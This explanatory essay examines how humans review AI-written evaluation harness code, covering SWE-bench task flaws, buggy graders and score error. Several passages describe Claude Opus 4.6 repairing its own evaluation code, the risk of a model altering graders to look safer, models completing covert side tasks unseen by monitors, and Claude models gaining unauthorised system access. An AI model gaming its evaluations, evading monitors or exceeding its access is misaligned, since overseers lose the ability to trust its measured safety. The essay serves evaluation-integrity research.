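# Human review of AI-written evaluation code and its limits at scale

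## What an evaluation harness does and why AI now writes parts of it

An evaluation harness is software that presents tasks to an AI model, runs the model, grades the results and reports a score. AI companies rely on harnesses to compare a new model with earlier ones and competitors' products, and to judge whether it has abilities dangerous enough to call for extra safeguards before release. Researchers outside the companies also run harnesses, often on the same public collections of tasks, called benchmarks.

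A harness is ordinary software with ordinary bugs, but its bugs are unusually hard to notice. Customers complain when a payment page breaks, whereas a harness that marks a correct answer wrong just reports a slightly lower percentage, with no sign of the error. Software teams usually have a second person read code before anyone relies on it. Language models now write and repair some harness code, and in at least one documented case a model did this for the harness that was evaluating it. How much a human reader can still catch depends on what each part of the harness does.

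### One coding task, from specification to score

Coding benchmarks show the parts of a harness most clearly because nearly every part is code. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6, the technical report it published with its model in February, includes two of these benchmarks. SWE-bench Verified has 500 real software problems that human engineers confirmed were solvable. Terminal-Bench 2.0 has 89 tasks that a model carries out by typing commands in a terminal. People built both benchmarks, so they show how a harness works but not how good AI-written harnesses are.

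In an invented task similar to those in SWE-bench, an open-source library that converts typed text into calendar dates crashes when a user writes the month as a single digit. The task specification consists of the model's instructions and the files and environment it is given. Here, it includes a bug report of a few paragraphs, a copy of the code from before the maintainers fixed it, and a container, which is an isolated software environment with the right programming language and packages. A reviewer can read the prose and configuration files in minutes, but needs much longer to judge whether the bug report gives a competent programmer enough information to write a fix that passes the tests.

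The environment also limits memory, processing power and time. For Terminal-Bench, Anthropic ran each task in its own isolated container, guaranteed it the resources the benchmark specifies, capped its use at three times that amount, and left the benchmark's time limits unchanged. A reviewer can easily miss settings like these because they take up only a few lines. But a memory limit that is too low will stop a correct solution before it finishes, and the harness will record a failure.

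Next the harness runs the model. It sends the specification, receives a command, executes it, returns the output, and repeats until the model signals that it has finished or the time runs out. The reviewer can read the code of this loop and the transcripts, which record what the model did during each run. Transcripts are informative, but there are far too many for a reviewer to read them all. Anthropic averaged its SWE-bench Verified result over 25 trials, or 12,500 attempts. When it tried a prompt to use tools ideally more than 100 times, the score rose from 80.8% to 81.4%. The choice of loop program can affect the score far more. When Anthropic ran OpenAI's GPT-5.2-Codex on Terminal-Bench, the model scored 57.5% with the Terminus-2 program and 64.7% with OpenAI's own Codex CLI.

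The grader then decides whether the attempt succeeded. For the date library, it copies the model's edit into a fresh container and runs two groups of tests, those that failed before the maintainers' fix and should now pass, and those that passed before it and should still pass. The benchmark's makers normally have a reference solution, an answer they take to be correct (also called the gold patch in coding benchmarks), and they check that the grader passes it. A grader can make a false accept, which means passing a wrong attempt, or a false reject, which means failing a correct one. The reviewer sees the tests and a script that converts their output into a verdict. Some graders contain no tests. Anthropic scored spreadsheets and slide decks in its internal finance evaluation mainly against rubrics, and a reviewer of that grader has to judge whether the criteria capture good work.

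Score aggregation is the code that turns many results into the reported number. Anthropic ran the 89 Terminal-Bench tasks 15 times each, for 1,335 attempts, and reported an average of 65.4%. It ran them in three batches at different times to reduce the effect of temporary server conditions. The script that computes such an average may be short, but it still has to handle attempts that crashed for reasons unrelated to the model. Suppose 35 of the 1,335 attempts had crashed this way. If the script counted them as failures, the score would be 65.4%, but if it dropped them, the same run would score about 67.2%. That difference is larger than the gap between the reported score and that of GPT-5.2, the nearest competitor in Anthropic's table, at 64.7%.

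Readers of the published score see none of this unless the company reports it. Small faults can matter because the gaps between leading models' scores are also small. One task on SWE-bench Verified is worth 0.2 percentage points, and Opus 4.6 and its predecessor, Opus 4.5, finished 0.1 points apart.

### How code review works

In most software teams, a programmer who wants to change shared code edits a copy and submits a pull request, which is a proposed change with a short description of its purpose. The team's software shows the lines removed and added, with a little of the surrounding code, and usually runs automatic tests. Another team member reads the change, asks questions, and either approves it or returns it for more work. After approval, the programmer merges it into the shared codebase.

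A reviewer has to work out what a change is for and whether the code does that and nothing else. The diff helps a lot with identifying the purpose but much less with finding side effects, because these often appear in files that the change does not touch.

A hypothetical repair to the date-library harness shows the difficulty. The harness stops overnight because one attempt produced an empty test log. A coding model proposes a three-line fix that treats an empty log as one without failures. The model describes the change accurately, the automatic tests pass, and the run now finishes. But an attempt that breaks the test program also leaves an empty log, so the harness will now count that attempt as a success. A reviewer who knows what causes empty logs will probably object, but a tired reviewer who wants to get the stalled run going again may well approve the fix.

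A human programmer could make the same error, but I infer that fewer people think the problem through when a model writes the fix. In ordinary review, both the author and the reviewer think about the change. With a model as the author, the reviewer may be the only person who ever works out what an empty log means, and is often the same person who asked for the fix and wants the run to finish.

### Anthropic's statement about Claude Opus 4.6

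The clearest public account of a laboratory in this position is section 1.2.4.4 of the Opus 4.6 system card. Anthropic disclosed there that, under time pressure, it had used Opus 4.6 extensively to debug the model's own evaluation infrastructure, analyse results and fix problems. Staff worked through Claude Code, which lets the model read and edit files and run commands. Anthropic acknowledged that a misaligned model, one whose goals conflict with its developers' intentions, could in this way influence the system that measures it.

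Anthropic names only time pressure as a cause, and the rest of the card makes that plausible. The capabilities chapter alone covers more than twenty benchmarks, and the company ran the safety evaluations on several versions of the model from different points in training. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz pointed out in *Claude Opus 4.6*, his review of the card, that only two months had passed since Opus 4.5. Anthropic also already gives its models work similar to repairing a harness. Claude writes more than 80% of the code that the company merges, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic warns Claude AI is building itself faster than expected*.

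Anthropic thought the risk was small in this instance because it believes models trained under its current standard practices are unlikely to have dangerous, coherent, misaligned goals, and because it had found no evidence of such goals in Opus 4.6. But it warned that as models improve and schedules stay tight, teams "may accept code changes they don't fully understand" or rely on a model for work that affects the integrity of an evaluation. The company wrote that it was monitoring this risk and developing mitigations.

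The statement is frank but short. It doesn't specify which evaluations the model repaired, how many changes it made, or who read them before they took effect. Outside readers can't tell whether Opus 4.6 fixed a few crashing scripts or rewrote graders.

### Replies from outside readers

The AI policy analyst Peter Wildeford, whose comments Mowshowitz reprinted, called the disclosure "Wild!" and complained more broadly that Opus 4.6 and other Claude models had done so much of the evaluating. He credited Anthropic with publishing detail that most companies would withhold, but said that transparency cannot replace oversight and called for independent evaluators with real authority. External testers took part in this release, but he thought they had too little time to run meaningful tests.

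Mowshowitz agreed with Wildeford and described most of the card as Claude evaluating Claude with little or no human supervision. He wrote that OpenAI had done the same with GPT-5.3-Codex. He was more concerned about later models than about Opus 4.6, which he would probably have been willing to release after proper testing. He no longer trusted Anthropic's procedures to uncover the relevant facts if releasing a future Opus 5 were a mistake. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge researcher on AI risk, also did not expect Opus 4.6 to be dangerous. He objected that rigour and outside scrutiny were shrinking as models approached the thresholds that matter most, and warned against punishing only the company that had been open about it.

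*When the evaluator becomes the evaluated*, a post submitted to the forum LessWrong, calls Anthropic's second reason circular, because clean results from tests that Opus 4.6 helped to repair are weak evidence that the model is harmless. The forum rejected the post under its rule against AI-written text, and its author acknowledges drafting it with four models, so the argument has to be judged on its merits. The objection holds for any test that Opus 4.6 repaired. But Anthropic also drew on staff reports from pilot use, studies of the model's internal computations, and tests by outside bodies such as the UK AI Security Institute, and a flawed repair to one of the company's own harnesses would not invalidate all of this evidence. The first reason, about training practices, does not depend on this harness, but it is a belief about models in general and does not check what this one did.

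### What later system cards add

Three of Anthropic's later system cards (Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026; Claude Opus 4.8, May 2026; Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, September 2026) have no heading about models repairing their own evaluation code, or about the mitigations Anthropic had said it was developing. This is limited evidence, since the cards are each more than 200 pages long and could mention either subject under another heading. It also does not show that the practice stopped.

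In the Mythos Preview card, Anthropic wrote that it had discovered oversights late in its evaluation process. These had put it at risk of underestimating the model's capabilities and overestimating how reliably it could monitor models' written reasoning. It was not confident that it had found all such problems. Anthropic did not attribute the oversights to AI-written code in this passage.

The later documents also use a model as a reviewer. The cards for Opus 4.8 and Fable 5.1 each include a section titled "Claude's review of this assessment". The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that, for its August 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic gave an instance of Claude Mythos 5 access to internal messages, documents and the codebase, and published the model's review of the report. A reviewer with that much access may notice things that a hurried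 employee misses, but its review does not meet the demand for independence. The post *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card* raises a related concern, that the model judges behind Opus 4.8's alignment assessment are very similar.

Anthropic announced the newest Claude models, Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, on 9 November 2026 in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). Mowshowitz's *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026) goes through their system card under 37 headings, none of which concerns evaluation code. He says he now concentrates on what is new in each card, so the omission may mean only that nothing on this point had changed.

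### Honest mistakes and models that shape their own tests

The debate involves two concerns. A change to the harness may be wrong by accident without anyone noticing, or a model with goals of its own might alter a grader or a setting to look safer or less capable than it is. The two reasons Anthropic gave in February 2026 for not being alarmed address only the second concern. A model with no hidden goals can still mistakenly write a fix that treats an empty log as a pass.

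The threat model in Anthropic's alignment risk update for Mythos Preview excludes risks from "honest mistakes". A finding of very low alignment risk is therefore not evidence that the harness is free of ordinary bugs.

Honest mistakes reach published results. In September 2025, Anthropic (2025) corrected wrong evaluation numbers in the May system card for Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4. The correct figures had appeared in a different document in August. Faults in an environment can also have effects beyond the score. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes three incidents, which the company disclosed on 30 July 2026, in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems. A misconfiguration in a third party's evaluation environment had given the models internet access while they were deliberately being run without cyber safeguards. Neither case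 is evidence about AI-written code in particular.

There is much less evidence of deliberate interference. Anthropic found no sign of it in Opus 4.6, though the model had become better at completing suspicious side tasks without alerting automated monitors. Mowshowitz argued that as this skill improves, observers will continue to see no deception, and at some point that may be because the deception is working. By September 2026, Anthropic rated Mythos 5.1 among the most capable models it had tested at such covert tasks, but found no long-term strategic deception when it monitored the model's internal use.

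Nobody has tried to hide an honest mistake, so a second reader or a well-chosen test has a fair chance of exposing it. A deliberate flaw would be harder to catch because the model would write it to escape the reviewer's notice. Most of the direct evidence on human review concerns honest mistakes, in benchmarks with human-written tests and in ordinary software teams, so applying it to AI-written harnesses is an inference.

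## Reading the task specification against its tests

A reviewer can find a bug report perfectly clear and still approve a task that rejects good solutions. Suppose the report for the invented date library describes a crash on dates with a single-digit month. If the tests call a function named `pad_month`, which the maintainers happened to add with their own fix, a programmer who repairs the crash another way will fail. The tests were fine for checking the maintainers' own code, so a reviewer can find the defect only by reading them together with the report.

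Coding benchmarks are prone to this because of how people build them. SWE-bench takes its tasks from real pull requests in open-source projects, with the linked bug report, called an issue, as the task specification and the pull request's tests as the tests. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* points out that programmers write such tests to validate one particular change, not to set a standard for every possible solution. Maintainers also settle many details in discussions that the model never sees.

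### Kinds of mismatch

An overly strict test accepts only one way of completing a task. In one task from Django, a framework for building websites, the issue describes a date-selection widget that crashes when someone submits an enormous year. Aggarwal and Hu (2026) point out in *Spec-Test Coverage Gap* that the test accepts only "0-0-0" as the widget's output, a value the issue never mentions. For other kinds of invalid date, the widget simply returns the user's own input. A programmer who extends that behaviour to enormous years will prevent the crash and still fail.

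A test of unrequested behaviour checks for something the task description does not include. *PAIChecker* (Wang, Xu and He, 2026) describes a task from the documentation tool Sphinx whose pull request closed three issues, although the task description covers only one. A model can fix that issue correctly and still fail because it did not fix the other two.

An underspecified prompt omits a requirement that the tests enforce and that a competent reader could not reasonably infer. The same gap can sometimes be described as a test of unrequested behaviour. OpenAI called such cases "wide tests" in February 2026 and renamed them "underspecified prompts" in July. The benchmark's makers can repair the task by removing the extra test or adding the missing sentence. A reviewer who has seen the reference solution may feel that the requirement was obvious all along. *Well-Specified and Well-Tested?*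 (2026) has a useful rule for this, which is to count anything a reader can learn only from the reference solution or the tests as missing from the task.

Low-coverage tests check too little, so they falsely accept incomplete or harmful fixes, whereas the other mismatches lead mainly to false rejects. The fix for another Django issue should stop a table's default sort order from affecting how the database groups results. *Repository-Grounded Rubrics for Execution-Free Evaluation of Coding Agents* (2026) notes that the tests use only the default order. A patch can therefore break queries in which the programmer chose an order explicitly and still be accepted by the grader.

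Sometimes the prompt and the tests contradict each other. A user of Pylint, a program that checks Python code, asked for it to follow a standard that puts data in the folder `~/.local/share`. The test requires the cache folder instead. None of the 30 best public submissions to SWE-bench Verified passed this task, but all 30 passed after Aggarwal and Hu loosened the test to accept other sensible locations.

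Aggarwal and Hu wrote their reading instructions for AI judges, but a person can follow them too. The reader lists everything the tests require, including names, values, messages and the order of results. For each item, the reader looks for a sentence in the specification or an established convention that settles it. If there is none, the reader tries to describe a reasonable, correct fix that would violate the requirement. If the reader can describe one, the test is too strict, even if most programmers would have made the choice the test requires.

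### The 2024 review and the 2026 re-audit

SWE-bench Verified exists because the original SWE-bench had many of these faults. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) describes how 93 Python developers screened 1,699 randomly chosen tasks. Each developer first had to pass a test based on 50 tasks that OpenAI's engineers had carefully labelled. Three developers then independently rated each task from 0 to 3 on how underspecified the issue was and on whether the tests would reject valid solutions. OpenAI used the most severe of the three ratings, so a single rating of 2 or above removed the task.

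The developers flagged 38.3% of the tasks for underspecified issues and 61.1% for tests that might reject valid solutions. OpenAI discarded 68.3% of the tasks, knowing it would lose some good ones, and chose the 500 tasks for SWE-bench Verified from the 540 or so left. GPT-4o's score rose from 16% on the original benchmark to 33.2% on SWE-bench Verified. The new set contained more easy tasks, which explains part of the rise, but scores also rose within individual difficulty levels.

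*Well-Specified and Well-Tested?* reports that the review took 1.05 person-hours and cost about $100 per task. At that rate, reviewing 1,699 tasks would take nearly 1,800 hours. The review was also less suited to finding weak tests, because the developers could report them only in a free-text field for other problems, while they had specific questions about vague issues and strict tests.

By early 2026, progress on SWE-bench Verified had slowed, with the best score rising from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. OpenAI wanted to know whether the remaining failures came from the models or the tasks. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026) reports OpenAI's review of 138 tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently over 64 runs. At least six experienced engineers independently reviewed each task, and another team checked every problem they flagged.

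The reviewers found material flaws in 82 of the 138 tasks (59.4%). The tests were too strict in 49 of them and covered unrequested behaviour in 26, and the remaining seven had other faults.

All 82 had passed the 2024 review. One severe rating was enough to remove a task, so none of the three developers who reviewed each task can have given it that rating. The 2026 engineers may have applied a stricter standard, so some of the 82 could reflect a difference of opinion. In other cases, including the two that OpenAI describes in detail, the earlier reviewers seem to have missed the problem.

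### The pylint task: a function nobody asked for

Pylint includes a tool called pyreverse, which draws diagrams of the classes in a program. A user complained that pyreverse ignored type hints, the labels programmers add to mark a value as text, a number and so on. The bug report is a good one, with a short example, the diagram pyreverse drew, and the output the user wanted, `a : String`.

The contributor who fixed the problem moved the code for reading type hints into reusable functions and wrote tests for them, according to the commit message in GitHub's *Use Python type hints for UML generation*. The test file imports one of these functions, `get_annotation`, by name, and Python cannot load the file if the function does not exist. If a model corrects the diagrams by changing pyreverse's existing code without adding this function, the import fails and none of the tests in that file run.

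A reviewer could catch this quickly by listing the names the tests import and searching for each one in the issue and the old code. Adding `get_annotation` to the prompt might not fully fix the problem, though. The commit message also mentions marking an attribute as optional based on its default value, but the user asked only to see `a : String`. The reviewer would also have to check whether the tests depend on that choice.

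### The sympy task: one issue out of three

SymPy is a Python library for algebra. Its function `nthroot_mod(a, n, p)` looks for whole numbers x such that xⁿ and a leave the same remainder when divided by p. In the issue, a user reports that the function misses the root x = 0 when a is 17 × 17, n is 5 and p is 17. Zero is a root here because 17 divides a. When p is prime and divides a, zero is the only root, so the fix can be very small.

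The pull request closed this issue and two others. According to its notes, the function now also supports composite moduli (non-prime values of p), which takes considerably more work. For example, to find the numbers whose squares leave remainder 4 when divided by 15, a programmer can solve the problem separately for 3 and 5 and then combine the answers, which gives 2, 7, 8 and 13. The task description contains only the issue about the missing zero, but the tests cover all three issues. OpenAI saw that models often made the described fix correctly but failed on the rest.

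Reading the tests carefully might not help much here, because a test with a composite modulus looks like ordinary thorough testing. The pull request's description is more useful, because it lists three issue numbers and the task includes only one of them. Wang and colleagues found 12 such tasks among the 500.

### What 59.4% means

The 59.4% figure is the share of flawed tasks among the 138 that OpenAI audited, not across all of SWE-bench Verified. OpenAI chose those tasks because a model had trouble with them, and unfair tests are one reason a model has trouble, so the sample was bound to contain a high share of flawed tasks. The 82 tasks found to be flawed make up about 16% of the benchmark's 500. If the engineers were right about those 82, then 16% is a minimum, because OpenAI did not re-audit the other 362 tasks.

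The sample also underrepresents tasks with low-coverage tests. These tests are easier to pass, so o3 would more often have solved such tasks, which left them out of the sample. The 16% therefore consists mostly of tasks whose tests reject correct work.

Three other groups have estimated how common flawed tasks are. In *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?*, a report for the research group Epoch AI, Brand and Denain (2025) examined 40 of the 85 tasks that none of five leading submissions had solved, and extrapolated from those. Wang and colleagues read all 500 tasks alongside the original pull requests and discussions. Aggarwal and Hu had two AI models rate all 500 for overspecified tests, which include both overly strict tests and tests of unrequested behaviour.

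| Source | Tasks examined | Flawed | Estimate for all 500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brand and Denain | 40 unsolved by five leading submissions | 14 | 5–10% |
| OpenAI, February 2026 | 138 that o3 did not solve consistently | 82 | at least 16% |
| Wang and colleagues | all 500 | 68 | 13.6% |
| Aggarwal and Hu | all 500, with AI judges | 117 | 23% |

The mismatch rate that Wang and colleagues found depended heavily on which tasks they checked. They found a mismatch in 41.2% of the 34 tasks that none of 131 AI systems had solved, but in only 5.7% of the tasks that more than 100 systems had solved. The benchmark and the criteria were the same for both groups.

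The two studies of all 500 tasks reached different results mainly because they counted different things. Aggarwal and Hu's judges flagged any test that would reject a reasonable alternative. Wang and colleagues counted an issue as incomplete only if a maintainer had asked for more information or the discussion had changed the request. They found just one task whose tests require exact wording that the issue omits. They also counted pull requests that introduced bugs or fixed only part of the problem, which Aggarwal and Hu were not looking for.

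To check the flags, Aggarwal and Hu had a model loosen the flagged tests. Of 2,186 patches that had failed the original tests, 61% passed the looser ones. That figure overstates how many patches were correct, because any weaker test lets some wrong ones through. When they forced the model to loosen tests that neither judge had flagged, 29% of the failed patches passed.

The best evidence on the other side comes from the projects' maintainers. *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reports that maintainers reviewed 31 patches covering 27 issues, and that the grader had rejected a valid patch for only one issue (3.7%). This is a different measure, because a test can be too strict even if it rejects no valid patch in a small sample. With only 27 issues, the true rate could be as high as about 19%. I would still give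 the maintainers' judgement considerable weight, because they know better than outside engineers which alternatives they would accept.

If 16% of the tasks have tests that reject correct work, a model that solved every other task and none of these would score about 84%. A higher score may not reflect better programming. OpenAI found that GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that the company considered almost impossible. In one, the tests require a parameter called `edit_only`, which the issue does not explicitly request. The model's written reasoning shows that it remembered the parameter from Django's later development. OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores and recommended SWE-Bench Pro instead. It withdrew that recommendation in July after estimating that about 30% of the newer benchmark's tasks were broken.

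### Why authors miss the gap

Someone who knows the intended solution fills in what the task specification leaves out, usually without noticing. Psychologists call this the curse of knowledge. *Outcome Knowledge and False Belief* describes an experiment in which people estimated the chances of different outcomes of President Nixon's planned visit to the USSR. After learning what happened, they remembered their estimates as closer to the actual result than they had been. *Political polarization* lists similar findings for writers, doctors and safety inspectors. Some of the inspectors wrongly assumed that site supervisors already knew certain practices.

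The effect also shapes what people expect of AI. Petrasch and Jucks (2026), in *Linguistic perspective-taking in verbal communication with LLMs*, showed 327 participants scenes between a student and a chatbot. In one, the chatbot says the cafeteria is still open, the student finds the doors locked, and she tells it, "Thanks for sending me to the cafeteria." Participants tended to expect the chatbot to recognise such remarks as sarcasm, although it had no way of knowing what had happened. An engineer writing a task for a model could easily make the same mistake. The contributor who had just written `get_annotation` probably regarded a test that called it as a test of the feature.

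Two earlier experiments that Petrasch and Jucks review suggest ways to reduce the problem. In one, speakers overestimated how well listeners would understand an ambiguous sentence, but bystanders who knew the intended meaning and did not speak made no such error. In the other, people stopped overestimating how clear their emails were after reading them aloud in a tone that contradicted what they meant. Neither experiment involved code review, so applying the results to benchmarks is an inference. But they support having someone other than the author read the task and look for interpretations that the wording allows but the author didn't intend.

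It also seems sensible to read the specification first, write down what would count as a correct solution, only then open the tests, and read the reference solution last. It is unclear whether this order makes much difference. When Aggarwal and Hu showed their AI judges the reference solution, 5 of 138 verdicts changed, compared with 6 when they simply ran the same judges again. People may be more easily influenced than these models, but the experiment did not test people.

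### When one model writes the specification, the solution and the tests

People wrote the SWE-bench tests discussed here to test their own projects. Some of these faults should be less common in a new benchmark if one model writes the specification, reference solution and tests together. The model can design the tests for the task, and nobody has to extract one issue from a pull request that fixed three.

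However, models also write tests that don't match the specification. *Consistency Meets Verification* (2026) examined a random sample of 100 invalid AI-written tests and found that 28% required behaviour that the specification did not. For example, a test might require a function to reorder the original list when the specification only requires it to return a sorted one. A reviewer can find this mismatch by comparing the test with the specification, as with `get_annotation`.

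A misunderstanding shared by the specification, the solution and the tests is much harder to find. If the model gets a requirement wrong and writes both the solution and the tests on that basis, they will agree with each other, and the specification may agree with them too. In that case, the reviewer can compare every line and find no mismatch, because the task itself differs from what its sponsor wanted to measure.

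In *On the risk of coding before testing*, Konstantinou, Tambon and Papadakis (2026) measured part of this effect. They had five models write solutions to short programming exercises, kept wrong solutions whose faults were not too obvious, and asked the models to write tests. Tests written in the same session as the faulty code detected about 14% of the faults, while tests written in a fresh session from the task description alone detected more, but still only about 25%. Asking a model to reason step by step did not help when it could see the faulty code. The experiment used smaller models, such as GPT-5-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, so the exact figures may not hold for a frontier model writing a benchmark.

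AI authorship could also remove a useful warning sign. OpenAI found its 82 flawed tasks by starting with those that a model kept failing. If the model under evaluation also wrote the tests, it would probably make the same arbitrary choices when solving the task and pass. Aggarwal and Hu found possible signs of this in four tasks that earlier reviewers had considered fine. Both AI judges found a requirement that the specification left open, yet nearly all the leading submissions passed. A competitor's model that tends to make different choices might fail such a task, and the benchmark would record this difference in style as a difference in ability.

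Generating the tests in a separate session, without showing the model the solution, should help catch errors that begin in the code. It doesn't help when the specification describes the wrong task. To catch that, the reviewer needs something the model did not write, such as a short note in which the person who commissioned the task explains what it should measure and which solutions should pass.

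## Reading the grading logic

A task with a clear specification and fair requirements can still produce wrong results if the code that checks those requirements has bugs. A reviewer can read most graders in a few minutes, but the most damaging lines often look like ordinary, careful programming.

### An 18-line grader

Suppose a benchmark gives the model a file of delivery records and asks which carrier was late most often, how many of its deliveries were late, and by how many days on average. The model has to write its three answers to a file called `answer.json`. This invented grader decides whether the attempt succeeded:

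```python
import json, math
from pathlib import Path

EXPECTED = {"carrier": "Nord", "late": 412, "mean_delay": 3.48}

def grade(workdir):
    """Return 1.0 if the attempt's answers are correct, else 0.0."""
    path = Path(workdir) / "answer.json"
    if not path.exists():
        return 0.0
    answer = json.loads(path.read_text())

    found = str(answer.get("carrier", "")).lower()
    checks = [EXPECTED["carrier"].lower() in found]

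    for key in ("late", "mean_delay"):
        try:
            value = float(answer[key])
            checks.append(math.isclose(value, EXPECTED[key], rel_tol=0.05))
        except (KeyError, ValueError):
            continue  # ignore malformed fields

    return 1.0 if all(checks) else 0.0
```

The names are clear, a missing file scores zero, and the reference solution passes. The grader nevertheless has three defects.

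The carrier check uses `in`, so any answer containing the letters "nord" passes. The programmer presumably wanted to accept "Nord Ltd" as well as "Nord". But if the records include a carrier named Nordsee, the grader accepts that too. A reviewer can spot the loose match immediately, but has to open the data to find out whether it lets wrong answers pass.

When a number is missing or has text attached, Python raises an error, the `except` line catches it, and the loop moves on without adding a check to the list, so an answer with the right carrier and no numbers passes. The comment makes this look like sensible caution, and a coding model asked to stop the grader crashing might well write code like this. To catch the defect, a reviewer has to follow the list to the last line and notice that the skipped checks are missing from it.

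The grader applies the 5% tolerance to both the average and the count. Some tolerance makes sense for an average, because programs round differently. A count involves no rounding, but the grader accepts any value from 392 to 433.

These defects can also combine. An attempt that answers "Nordsee", "388 deliveries" and "2.9 days" gets everything wrong and scores 1.0.

### What appears only when the grader runs

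The code doesn't show how often these defects matter. That depends partly on whether models write "412" or "412 deliveries", and on whether their wrong answers tend to fall within the tolerance. For example, if models often drop the 15 late deliveries recorded with two-digit years, they will report 397 late deliveries and an average delay of 3.41 days, and the grader will pass that answer every time.

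Other faults depend on code elsewhere in the harness. If the answer file is not valid JSON, `json.loads` raises an error that this function doesn't catch, so the calling code determines what happens to the attempt. If the harness reuses a working folder, an attempt that writes nothing may get credit for the previous attempt's file. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* lists leftover files as one cause of unreliable results and recommends starting every attempt in a clean environment.

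Making a grader stricter also has risks. Claude Opus 4.5 first scored 42% on CORE-Bench, which tests whether a model can reproduce published research results. A researcher at Anthropic then found several bugs, including a grader that rejected "96.12" because it expected "96.124991…". After the company fixed the bugs and ran the model in a less restrictive program, the score rose to 95%. An unknown part of that increase came from the change of program.

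A standard check for a new grader is that it passes the reference solution, but the delivery grader shows that this proves little. Shi, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Who Grades the Graders?*, found the same weakness in graders written by AI. Their company, Scale AI, used coding models to write 603 graders for office tasks such as financial memos, and every grader gave the reference answer full marks. For 38 tasks, the team changed the most important number in the finished document. None of the 38 graders failed the altered version. Twenty-five still gave it full marks, and the other 13 marked the item wrong but lowered the total score by only 0.4% to 10.7%, because that item was a small part of a weighted average.

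A reviewer could find the small weights by asking how far the score would fall if the most important fact were wrong. The experiment tested only one kind of error and included no human-written graders for comparison, so it doesn't show that models write worse graders than people do.

### How grader errors change a score

For a grader that can only pass or fail an attempt, two error rates are enough to work out the effect on the score. Let p be the model's true success rate, α the rate of false accepts among wrong attempts, and β the rate of false rejects among correct ones. On average, the harness will report:

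observed pass rate = p(1 − β) + (1 − p)α

Suppose the harness marks 5% of wrong attempts correct (α = 0.05) and 10% of correct attempts wrong (β = 0.10). If a model's true rate is 60%, correct attempts contribute 54 points and wrong ones contribute 2, so the harness reports 56%. If the true rate is 70%, they contribute 63 and 1.5 points, and the harness reports 64.5%. The reported gap between the two models is 8.5 points, while the true gap is 10.

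Rearranging the formula gives α + p(1 − α − β), so the measured gap between any two models is the true gap multiplied by 1 − α − β, or 0.85 in this example. A laboratory would need nearly 50% more attempts to distinguish these two models with the same confidence, assuming the attempts are independent. Extra attempts reduce random noise, but they don't remove the bias, because a faulty check keeps making the same mistake.

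Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, derive an equivalent formula for models that act as graders and show that reported scores are too high when the true rate is below α/(α + β) and too low when it is above. In the example, this threshold is one third. A model that solves 10% of the tasks would score 13.5%, and a perfect model would score 90%. A benchmark with these error rates would therefore understate how much models had improved.

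### When rankings reverse

If the grader's false-accept rate α and false-reject rate β are the same for every model, the scores are wrong but the models normally stay in the right order. The order can change when these rates differ between models. Suppose model A's true success rate is 70% and model B's is 65%. The grader rejects 10% of each model's correct attempts, but it accepts 5% of A's wrong attempts and 20% of B's. A then scores 64.5% and B scores 65.5%, so the weaker model ranks higher.

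The delivery grader could produce this kind of difference. If B habitually adds units to its numbers and A does not, the grader will check A's numbers and skip B's.

Anthropic describes a benchmark by METR in which several tasks instructed models to reach a stated score, but the grader required them to exceed it. This penalised models that followed the instructions, such as Claude, while models that ignored the target did better. In code, such a fault can be as small as `>` instead of `>=`, and a reviewer would have to compare the code with the instructions to notice it.

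*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) reports a case in which LLM judges reversed the accuracy ranking of two small models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B. The small models answered multiple-choice biology questions, and two larger models judged whether their reasoning led to the correct answer, without seeing the final choice. Gemma 3 had answered 76.6% correctly and Qwen 71.8%, but the judges put Qwen ahead by 12.7 and 11.5 points. This happened mainly because they rejected about 25% of Gemma 3's correct answers and only 1–3% of Qwen's. Some of these rejections may have been fair, since a model can choose the right answer for a bad reason.

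If a laboratory knows α and β, it can correct a score by subtracting α and dividing the result by 1 − α − β. To estimate the two rates, people have to label a sample of attempts as right or wrong. Fiedler found that reusing labels from one model for another can be dangerous. Correcting both models' scores with the error rates measured on Qwen increased Qwen's false lead to 33.0 points with one judge and 21.8 with the other.

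### How often coding benchmarks accept wrong work

*TESTJACK* (Yao, Wang et al., October 2026) presents a system that searches for wrong attempts among those that a coding benchmark has passed. An AI agent running on GPT-5.5 breaks the task description into separate requirements and looks for any that the attempt may violate. It writes a test for each suspected violation and keeps the test only if the reference solution passes and the attempt fails. A reviewer agent then rejects any test that requires something the task description does not. If at least one test survives, TestJack refutes the attempt.

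The team collected 8,862 attempts by recent Claude, GPT and Gemini models on five benchmarks. The benchmarks' own tests had passed 4,487 of these attempts. TestJack refuted 1,545 of those passes (34.4%), which lowers the overall pass rate from 50.6% to 33.2%.

α is a share of wrong attempts, so it differs from the 34.4%, which is a share of passes. The counts give a rough estimate of α if the original tests never failed a correct attempt and TestJack's verdicts were all correct.

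| Benchmark | Attempts | Passed | Refuted | Share of passes refuted | Implied α |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSWE | 6,236 | 2,848 | 1,240 | 43.5% | 27% |
| SkillsBench | 85 | 55 | 10 | 18.2% | 25% |
| SWE-Marathon | 79 | 28 | 15 | 53.6% | 23% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 1,000 | 805 | 61 | 7.6% | 24% |
| SWE-bench Pro | 1,462 | 751 | 219 | 29.2% | 24% |

The share of refuted passes varies sevenfold, but the implied α hardly varies. SWE-bench Verified has a low share mainly because most of its attempts were correct, so its tests had few wrong ones to accept. Its tests also reject some correct work, as the audits of its task specifications showed, and accounting for this would raise the estimate of α.

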